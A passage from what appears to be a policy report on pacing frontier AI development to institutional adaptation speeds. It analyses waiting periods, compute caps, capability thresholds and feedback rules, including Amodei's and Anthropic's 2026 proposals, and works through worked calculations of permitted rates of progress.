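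A second experiment, reported in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, resembles a choice between two pacing policies. Some bacteria faced doses that rose by 50% or 100% at each step, however well they were coping. For others, the dose followed the highest concentration in which they could grow. With the antibiotic piperacillin, all the remaining bacteria on the 50% schedule died once the dose passed about 32 milligrams per litre, on day 13. The bacteria whose dose followed their progress were growing at only 8 milligrams per litre, but they were still alive. Early success on the fixed schedule was therefore a poor guide to how much the bacteria could tolerate.

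The amount of change a system can withstand can depend on how fast the change happens. *The limit of resistance to salinity in the freshwater cyanobacterium Microcystis aeruginosa* reports that the amount of salt these organisms could withstand varied with how fast it increased. If institutions are similar, a government can't assume that a deficit they tolerated in slow periods is safe when change is faster.

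Variety also helps populations adapt. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to a range of antibiotic doses. Their initial genetic diversity influenced whether they survived, as theory predicts, and so did their size. This weakly supports letting American states try different AI laws, since one may find an approach that others can adopt.

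None of these experiments gives a value of e for institutions, and theory doesn't even settle its sign. Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater (2024) show in *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* that a population under severe stress may adapt faster, slower or at the same pace, depending on how stress and competition affect births and deaths. Evolutionary rescue also works through the deaths of most individuals. An economy can adapt that way when new firms replace old ones, but few people would let most hospitals or courts fail so that the best could take over.

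### Why recorded lags mislead

Historical data can understate lags, even for a period of slow change, because it often leaves out unfinished cases. Suppose ten countries began writing rules for a new technology five years ago. Six finished, after an average of three years, and four are still working. If a country that hasn't finished is equally likely to finish in any year, a better estimate of the average lag is the total years worked by all ten countries divided by the number that finished, which is (6 × 3 + 4 × 5) ÷ 6, or about 6.3 years.

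This error is larger for recent cases. A list of completed reforms compiled in December 2026 can include a reform that began in 2024 only if it took less than three years, while one that began in 1990 could have taken 36. Lags would therefore seem to shorten just as AI sped up, even if no institution had changed its pace. An analyst could easily mistake this for evidence of a high elasticity.

Failures are also missing from the record. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains that biologists often infer evolutionary rescue in nature only afterwards, because a population survived severe stress. Histories of institutions have a similar bias if they cover the regulators that survived a new technology and leave out those that governments abolished or bypassed.

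Another bias comes from technologies that had to wait for institutions. A new drug can't go on sale until a regulator approves it, so regulators seem to keep up with new drugs perfectly. Predictions based on this record would be far too optimistic about how regulators would handle AI released without approval.

Waiting for institutions can also produce a false elasticity. Suppose one agency has a lag of four years and its government lets technology advance by 1 unit a year. A second agency has a lag of one year, and its government allows 4 units a year. Comparing the two gives e = 1, as though agencies fell no further behind when technology sped up, although neither agency would change its lag if that happened. A successful pacing policy would create this pattern, because it would allow faster progress wherever institutions were already fast.

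### Data that would measure the elasticity

With two observations of the same institution at different speeds, the elasticity is:

e = −ln(L₁/L₀) ÷ ln(g₁/g₀)

If the speed doubles and the lag grows by half, e is about −0.58. With more observations, researchers can plot the logarithm of the lag against the logarithm of the speed and measure the slope. They would need start and end dates for every case, including those still open, and a single definition of "finished". They would also need records of staffing and later repairs, so that they don't mistake the effects of extra money or careless work for faster adaptation.

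A suitable test needs a change in speed that comes from outside the institution. Anthropic's scans of open-source software might provide one, since some projects received large numbers of reports before others did. If the order of the scans was unrelated to how quickly the maintainers worked, researchers could compare repair times between similar projects that received many reports and few. The result would apply to volunteer programmers but might not apply to courts, where researchers could compare districts in which lawyers adopted AI at different times. A national legislature passes too few laws on AI to give a precise estimate, but data from American states could suggest a range.

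Researchers should also measure what happens when change slows. An agency that hired staff during a boom may keep them afterwards, so its lag would stay short even with less pressure. Pacing would then reduce its deficit by more than one would predict from an elasticity measured during the boom.

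## Turning a target rate into a rule for developers

A developer can't obey a target rate directly. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training ends, and the overall pace depends on all the leading developers. But each developer controls how much computing power it uses for research, when it starts training a model, and what it uses the model for afterwards. A pacing rule has to restrict at least one of these.

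| Rule | How it controls speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cap | Limits the growth of computing power or measured capability | Better methods get more progress from the same computing power, or developers hide and relabel work |
| Waiting period | Keeps each new model out of AI research for a fixed time | Research continues with the previous model, or each generation becomes a bigger step |
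| Threshold | Stops development at a set capability until the developer shows adequate safeguards | Tests miss a danger, or officials accept weak safeguards under pressure |
| Feedback rule | Lowers the permitted rate as the measured adaptation deficit grows | Measurements arrive too late, or somebody redefines the deficit |

### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed thresholds and a waiting period, the latter meant to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable frontier model could not help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

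The thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is also open to limiting the computing power used for AI research, but prefers thresholds because they reward companies for building safer technology. He suggested that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to order a pause.

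Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it immediately. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that it may lengthen the 14 days over time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.

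*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passages that set out the 60 to 90 days and the 14 days. Those passages do not derive either period from an institution's measured lag. Anthropic linked the six weeks to its own safety work. According to Parekh, Amodei called six weeks a lot in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That indicates how much time a company thinks it can spare, which may be far from how much a court or a security team needs.

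### How much a waiting period slows AI

Suppose each generation of models adds a step S to AI's abilities and takes B days to build. If a wait of W days is fully additional, meaning that nobody makes any progress on the next generation until it ends, the rate is:

rate = S / (B + W)

If a generation takes 180 days to build:

- a 14-day wait cuts the pace by about 7%
- a 60-day wait cuts it by 25%
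- a 90-day wait cuts it by a third

Solving the formula for the wait needed to reach a target rate g∗ gives W = S/g∗ − B. In the earlier four-domain example, the security team could handle only half the actual speed of progress in hacking. Slowing progress to that rate would require a wait of 180 days, twice the upper end of Amodei's initial range. A one-time delay of six weeks has no lasting effect on the rate.

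A waiting period is most useful if AI makes research much faster. Even if developers could build a new generation in a day, a 90-day wait added in full to that time would allow only about four generations a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

But researchers keep working during the wait, using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. If they work at a fraction f of the speed the new model would allow, a wait of W days adds only (1 − f) × W days. At 80% of that speed, a 90-day wait adds 18 days to each generation and cuts the pace by 9% instead of a third.

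Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days in total and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that the proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

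Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results from the project's own modelling.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The six-week delay in pretraining, during which other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

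A developer can also offset a wait by taking larger steps. If each generation is a 50% bigger improvement but takes no longer to build, a 90-day wait doesn't slow the pace, since 1.5S/270 equals S/180. For a 14-day wait, steps only 8% bigger are enough. If steps that are 50% bigger take proportionally longer to build, the developer still gains by waiting less often, and the 90-day wait cuts the pace by 25% instead of a third.

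Bigger steps are harder for institutions to handle, so a waiting period needs to come with a limit on step size. Amodei's version would also have to define "significantly greater" capabilities. If the definition sets the threshold too high, a developer could make ten small improvements in a row and never have to wait.

### Caps on research

Nardo's cap on training runs needed a base year and risked a build-up of unused computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) avoid much of this by letting companies use all their chips but capping the share that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research.

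A fixed cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research mostly delays that research once. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, so a 15% cap cuts the computing power for that research by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI chip capacity, the amount used for the research would return to its original level in about 15 months and keep growing just as fast. To hold that growth to Nardo's 1.58-fold a year, the regulator would have to cut the permitted share by about half every year.

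Enforcement would rely on records of every computing job. Companies would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, publish the totals, and let an independent auditor check them. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define, and a company could still hide or misreport some of its computing power.

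The source of the computing power for safety research also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the risk to 51%. With the same limit on lost services, the best tested rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. But taking computing power from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, so courts and schools would get no extra time to adapt.

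### Thresholds that open when safeguards are ready

With a threshold, as with Pachocki's limits, the wait depends on how long the safety work takes. If preparing the safeguards takes A days and happens while the developer builds the next model, the rate is S divided by the longer of A and B. If the safeguards take 300 days and the model takes 180, AI progress slows by 40%. Faster safety research would automatically allow faster progress.

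Amodei's thresholds depend only on safety and security, but a government could add other conditions. For example, it could bar developers from training their next model until maintainers have patched most of the serious flaws that the last one found.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as adequate. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are probably unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models. For now, he prefers caps on research computing power to thresholds. Parekh describes the power to stop a training run as close to a "license to train", and calls it the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay.

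OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a looser version on the same day as Amodei. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and log-perplexity would be one way to measure progress. Parekh notes that the proposal names no government role and no means of enforcement. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the principle, but a developer that sets the threshold and judges its own safeguards can pass whenever it likes.

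### Feedback rules and late measurements

A feedback rule bases the permitted rate on how far behind an institution is. Anthropic adopted a crude version when it promised to extend its pretraining delay if safety work is behind in January.

The main danger is overshoot. Between the moment the deficit reaches the limit and the moment developers slow down, it keeps growing:

overshoot = (rate of AI progress − rate of adaptation) × total delay

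For example, the agency that can complete 2 units of adaptation a year falls behind by 1 unit a year when AI advances by 3. Its tolerated deficit is 4. If the agency's figures are nine months old when the regulator receives them, and a new limit takes three months to come into force, the total delay is a year and the overshoot is 1 unit. The regulator therefore has to act when the measured deficit reaches 3.

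If a regulator waited for a reading of 4 before halting AI progress, the deficit would reach 5 before the halt began. It would then fall to 2 before the regulator learned that it was back below 4 and let progress resume. This cycle would repeat every four and a half years, with progress halted for a year and a half and the deficit still above the tolerated level for a third of the time. Acting at a reading of 3 instead would keep the deficit between 1 and 4.

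The margin also has to allow for errors in measuring AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the historical rate was 1.5 units a year, the best estimate is now 3 units, but the true rate could be 4.5. At that rate, the agency's deficit would grow by 2.5 units during the year's delay, so the regulator should act when the deficit reaches 1.5 units. If AI might be advancing by 6 units a year, the regulator has no time to react even when the deficit is zero, so it has to limit the rate in advance.

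A margin based on past speeds could easily be too small. The most bullish of these forecasters had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November 2026, all of them expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

A gradual rule causes less disruption than a sudden halt. With the same one-year delay, the regulator could permit 3 − D/3 units of progress a year, where D is the latest measured deficit. AI would advance by 3 units a year while the agency was up to date, then slow towards 2 as the deficit rose towards 3 without exceeding it.

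If the regulator responded much more strongly, cutting the permitted rate by more than about 0.37 units for each unit of deficit, the deficit would swing above and below its final level. Above about 1.57 units, the swings would grow instead of dying out. Both figures halve if the delay is two years, so a regulator with slower data has to respond more gently and keep a larger margin.

### Small firms, capture and foreign rivals

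Audits and embedded evaluators don't cost much less for a small company than for a large one, so they could burden small firms most. Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. But a small developer that catches up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit the companies they govern. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The form of the rule also affects who profits. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, while thresholds would not.

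Some of Amodei's other positions would limit what Anthropic could gain from a weak federal law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for decisions to block a model. Companies could still influence where the thresholds are set, so the government would need its own experts to check their advice.

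Foreign rivals are the harder problem. By Amodei's estimate, American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and just over two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei argues that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter export controls. This is plausible for a delay of a few months, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement.

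A company can make its slowdown conditional on what its rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which one company stops capabilities research, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The option to resume limits how much a company loses by pausing first. Irving concedes that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether a pause was working, and that they rarely act on such evidence.

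### Revising the rule without always loosening it

A fixed wait between generations allows faster progress as build times fall. If AI cuts the time needed to build a generation from 180 to 90 days, a 90-day wait allows one step every 180 days, the same pace as with no wait before the speedup. To keep to one step every 270 days, the wait would have to grow to 180 days. A law should therefore specify the target rate and the formula for the wait, so that the wait adjusts to the latest build times and step sizes. It should also require regular reviews of the institutions' lags and capacities.

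Reviews will face pressure to loosen the rule, because developers have billions of dollars at stake and the people who benefit from caution are less organised. Random measurement errors make this worse. Suppose the true deficit is exactly at the limit, so each yearly measurement is equally likely to come out above or below it. If the regulator loosens the rule after a low reading but finds reasons to ignore high ones, it has a 94% chance of loosening the rule at least once in four years. Requiring two low readings in a row before loosening reduces this to 50%, but a single high reading should be enough to tighten the rule.

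If a review is late, the existing limit should stay in force, or developers could gain from delaying the review. Tightening the limit automatically would give them a reason to help the agency finish on time, but it would also punish them for the agency's own failures. The law should also define the deficit before the review, so that officials can't make it shrink on paper, as happened with NIST's backlog.

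The agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the wait, which would help counter lobbying. But a rule that could only get stricter would be a mistake, because a government that paid for more evaluators or faster courts would get no extra progress. Legislators should specify in advance how much measured improvement in an institution's capacity would justify a shorter wait.

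## A full calculation and its range of error

A law that sets a target rate has to state it as a number. The calculation below converts three institutions' lags into a rule for developers. Its six starting numbers are illustrative, and the report later replaces some of them with numbers based on evidence.

The unit is one doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Each institution responds at a rate proportional to its deficit, so the rate of AI progress it permits is the tolerated deficit divided by the institution's time constant.

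| Illustrative institution | Tolerated deficit | What the institution is ready for when AI reaches that deficit | Time constant | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 1 doubling | One-hour tasks, when AI can do two-hour tasks | 0.5 years | 2 doublings a year |
| Frontier regulation | 3 doublings | One-hour tasks, when AI can do 8-hour tasks | 3 years | 1 doubling a year |
| Workforce retraining | 6 doublings | One-hour tasks, when AI can do 64-hour tasks | 10 years | 0.6 doublings a year |

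Retraining permits the lowest rate, so the illustrative target is 0.6 doublings a year, which is one doubling every 20 months or growth of about 52% a year. METR's latest measured pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, is 3.3 doublings a year. That is more than five times the target and faster than even cyber defence permits.

Retraining has the lowest permitted rate and so sets the long-run limit, but the other two institutions would exceed their tolerated deficits sooner. If all three were fully up to date today and AI kept its present pace, cyber defence would exceed its deficit after five and a half months, regulation after 13 months, and retraining after two years. A government planning a slowdown for 2028 should therefore worry about cyber defence first.

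The last step is to turn the target into a required wait between generations of models. If developers take 180 days to build each generation, each one adds about 1.6 doublings at today's pace. Holding progress to 0.6 doublings a year would then require a wait of about 820 days between generations, even if no research continued during the wait. Amodei's 90-day wait would slow progress to 2.2 doublings a year, still above all three limits. Because each generation adds more than one doubling at once, the security team would also exceed its tolerated deficit for about three months after every release, unless developers made each generation a smaller advance.

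### How far the illustrative answer moves

Leaving out retraining raises the target rate from 0.6 to 1 doubling a year, because regulation becomes the limiting institution. The increase comes from a different decision about whether progress should wait for workers, not from any change in AI or the institutions.

Errors in the inputs can move the answer further. If the tolerated deficit and the time constant for retraining could each be wrong by a factor of two, the rate that retraining permits could be anywhere from 0.15 doublings a year (3 doublings over 20 years) to 2.4 (12 over 5 years). Regulation still permits only 1, so these errors could cut the overall target by three-quarters or raise it by at most two-thirds.

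This lopsidedness affects any calculation that takes the lowest of several uncertain rates. Suppose each of the six inputs is equally likely to be half its stated value, correct, or double. Of the 729 combinations, 60% give an answer below 0.6 and 20% give one above. A target calculated from best guesses is therefore more likely to be too fast than too slow. Still, no combination gives more than 2.4 doublings a year, so today's pace is too fast for all of them on these illustrative inputs.

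Response elasticity, the percentage by which a lag shortens when change speeds up by 1%, seems at first to have a smaller effect on the overall answer. The next table assumes the time constants come from a period when AI advanced by 0.5 doublings a year.

| Illustrative institution | Permitted rate at elasticity −0.5 | At 0 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce retraining | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
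| Frontier regulation | 0.79 | 1 | 2 |
| Cyber defence | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |

The figure for retraining hardly changes because its past deficit of 5 doublings was already close to the tolerated 6. The figure for cyber defence changes most because its tolerated deficit is four times its past one.

The past rate of 0.5 doublings a year is a guess, though, and is low for AI. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the long run and 131 days since 2023, or 1.9 and 2.8 doublings a year. If the lags came from a period with 1.9 doublings a year, an elasticity of 0.5 would lower the target to 0.19, and an elasticity of −0.5 would raise it to 0.87. The effect of elasticity reverses because the target is now slower than the past rate, and an institution that responds faster under pressure takes longer to respond when progress slows.

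| Change to the illustrative calculation | Overall target, in doublings a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Leave out retraining | 1 |
| Both cyber inputs wrong by up to a factor of two | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Both regulation inputs wrong by up to a factor of two | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Both retraining inputs wrong by up to a factor of two | 0.15 to 1 |
| Elasticity of −0.5 to 0.5, past rate 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
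| Elasticity of −0.5 to 0.5, past rate 1.9 | 0.19 to 0.87 |

The inputs for retraining matter most. Its tolerated deficit and time constant affect the result equally, but research can reduce the uncertainty only in the time constant.

### Replacing illustrative inputs with evidence

The pace of AI is the best-supported number. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times, including those for tasks that few people or nobody had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the present pace between about 3 and 3.7 doublings a year. The doubling time could also change if the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

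The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. The error would mostly cancel out if a regulator compared this year's models with last year's. But if a security team had prepared for attacks that take people ten hours and wanted to know whether AI had passed that point, the error would be larger than the team's tolerated deficit.

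The unit is doubtful for retraining because it mostly reflects technical work. METR also explains that its human times resemble those of a new hire, not of someone who knows the project. Naam estimated from benchmarks that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. This gap is seven doublings, more than the entire deficit allowed for workers in the example.

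#### Cyber defence

Companies' patching records give a lag for cyber defence. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports figures from Verizon's annual breach study, which tracked flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists because attackers are known to have used them. In the year to October 2025, the median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days, up from 32. If the response is proportional, the time constant is the median divided by 0.69, or 62 days. That is about 0.17 years, a third of the illustrative value.

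The gap between closed and downloadable models is a possible basis for the tolerated deficit. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the downloadable model with the best hacking skills at the time of its tests, trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. At AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the gap is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. If defenders get the best closed models immediately and attackers have to wait for downloadable ones, defenders can tolerate being about that far behind. Dividing by 0.17 years gives a permitted rate of 5 to 9 doublings a year, so these companies could apparently handle AI progress faster than today's.

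That is probably too generous. The median may cover only finished cases, and organisations fully fixed just 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The lag also grew as the typical organisation's workload rose from 11 listed flaws to 16, which implies an elasticity of about −0.8.

Other measures of the same year give different elasticities. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. The number of cases rose by 78% in a year, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. If cases close at a constant rate, this implies an elasticity of about −0.4. But the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, which implies an elasticity of zero.

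At an elasticity of −0.8, the permitted rate for a deficit of one doubling falls from 5.9 to about 3.2 doublings a year. This assumes that the past rate of progress in hacking was 1.5 doublings a year, as AISI estimated in November 2025, and that flaws arrive in proportion to the speed of AI progress. There is no evidence for the second assumption.

Organisations closed about 59% more cases within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024, according to Abbasi's figures for Qualys. The increase would have been zero if capacity were fixed and 78% if the response were fully proportional. These figures are less stark than the conclusion of Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* that manual patching "has hit a hard ceiling". Qualys also has an interest in finding a ceiling, because it promotes automated patching as the answer.

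Volunteer maintainers are in a much worse position. At their recent pace, they need almost four years to clear their backlog. If the tolerated deficit is one doubling, AI could therefore progress by only about 0.27 doublings a year.

Slowing AI may also help security teams less than the formula suggests. If the downloadable models that attackers use always trail closed models by five months, halving the pace of progress halves both the team's deficit and the number of doublings by which attackers trail. The team is then safe only if its lag is shorter than five months, whatever the pace. A slowdown does help if attackers instead trail by a fixed number of doublings, but it backfires if it applies only to the closed models that defenders rely on.

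#### Regulation and retraining

If people tolerated a deficit of 3, the EU's 80 months from proposal to duties would permit 0.45 doublings a year. California's three months would permit 12, but that period starts at the governor's signature, so it excludes the time spent writing the law. For retraining, Lehr and Restrepo's estimated time constant of 37 years for routine jobs would permit 0.16 doublings a year, or about one every six years. No published evidence supports the tolerated deficits assumed here, and nobody has measured how much retraining one doubling requires.

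| Who has to adapt | Lag from evidence | Tolerated deficit | Permitted rate, in doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies patching known-exploited flaws | 62 days | 0.9 to 1.5 doublings, from the gap to downloadable models | 5 to 9 |
| EU regulators and regulated firms | 80 months | 3 doublings, illustrative | 0.45 |
| Volunteer software maintainers | almost 4 years | 1 doubling, illustrative | 0.27 |
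| American workers in routine jobs | 37 years | 6 doublings, illustrative | 0.16 |

Using evidence where it exists therefore lowers the answer from 0.6 to 0.16. The highest rate is still more than fifty times the lowest, so neither 0.6 nor 0.16 should be written into law.

If workers, volunteer maintainers or EU-style regulation have to keep up with AI, its present pace is too fast. This holds even if both inputs for each of them are too strict by a factor of two. The evidence doesn't show that the pace is too fast if only companies that patch known flaws have to keep up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has to keep up, and better measurements of AI would do little to settle it.

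### A checklist for any proposed target

1. Is the unit stated, and are its steps comparable? Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more unit is always the same amount of extra heat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. A target in doublings should therefore say which range of task lengths its lags come from.

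2. Was the number derived from a lag, or attached to one afterwards? A quick test is to double the lag and see whether the proposed number would change. Nardo's 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would have stayed the same, because it came from a separate suggestion.

3. Is the tolerated deficit explicit? If it isn't, multiply the proposed rate by the claimed lag. Someone who proposes one doubling a year and says that legislatures need seven years has accepted laws written for AI with a time horizon 128 times shorter.

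4. Does the calculation count any lag twice? Compare the total with the calendar time between the first and last events. Adding up the EU's stages gives 94 months instead of 80, which would wrongly cut the permitted rate from 0.45 to 0.38. In the illustrative example, if retraining can't begin until a law pays for it, the two time constants add up to 13 years and the rate falls to 0.46. But if the ten years for retraining already include the wait for the law, adding another three is a mistake.

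5. Is there a range, and does the policy change within it? A range of 0.15 to 1 doubling a year is wide, but all of it is well below the present 3.3, so it supports slowing down without settling by how much. The evidence on patching gives 0.27 to 9, which doesn't even settle whether AI should slow down.
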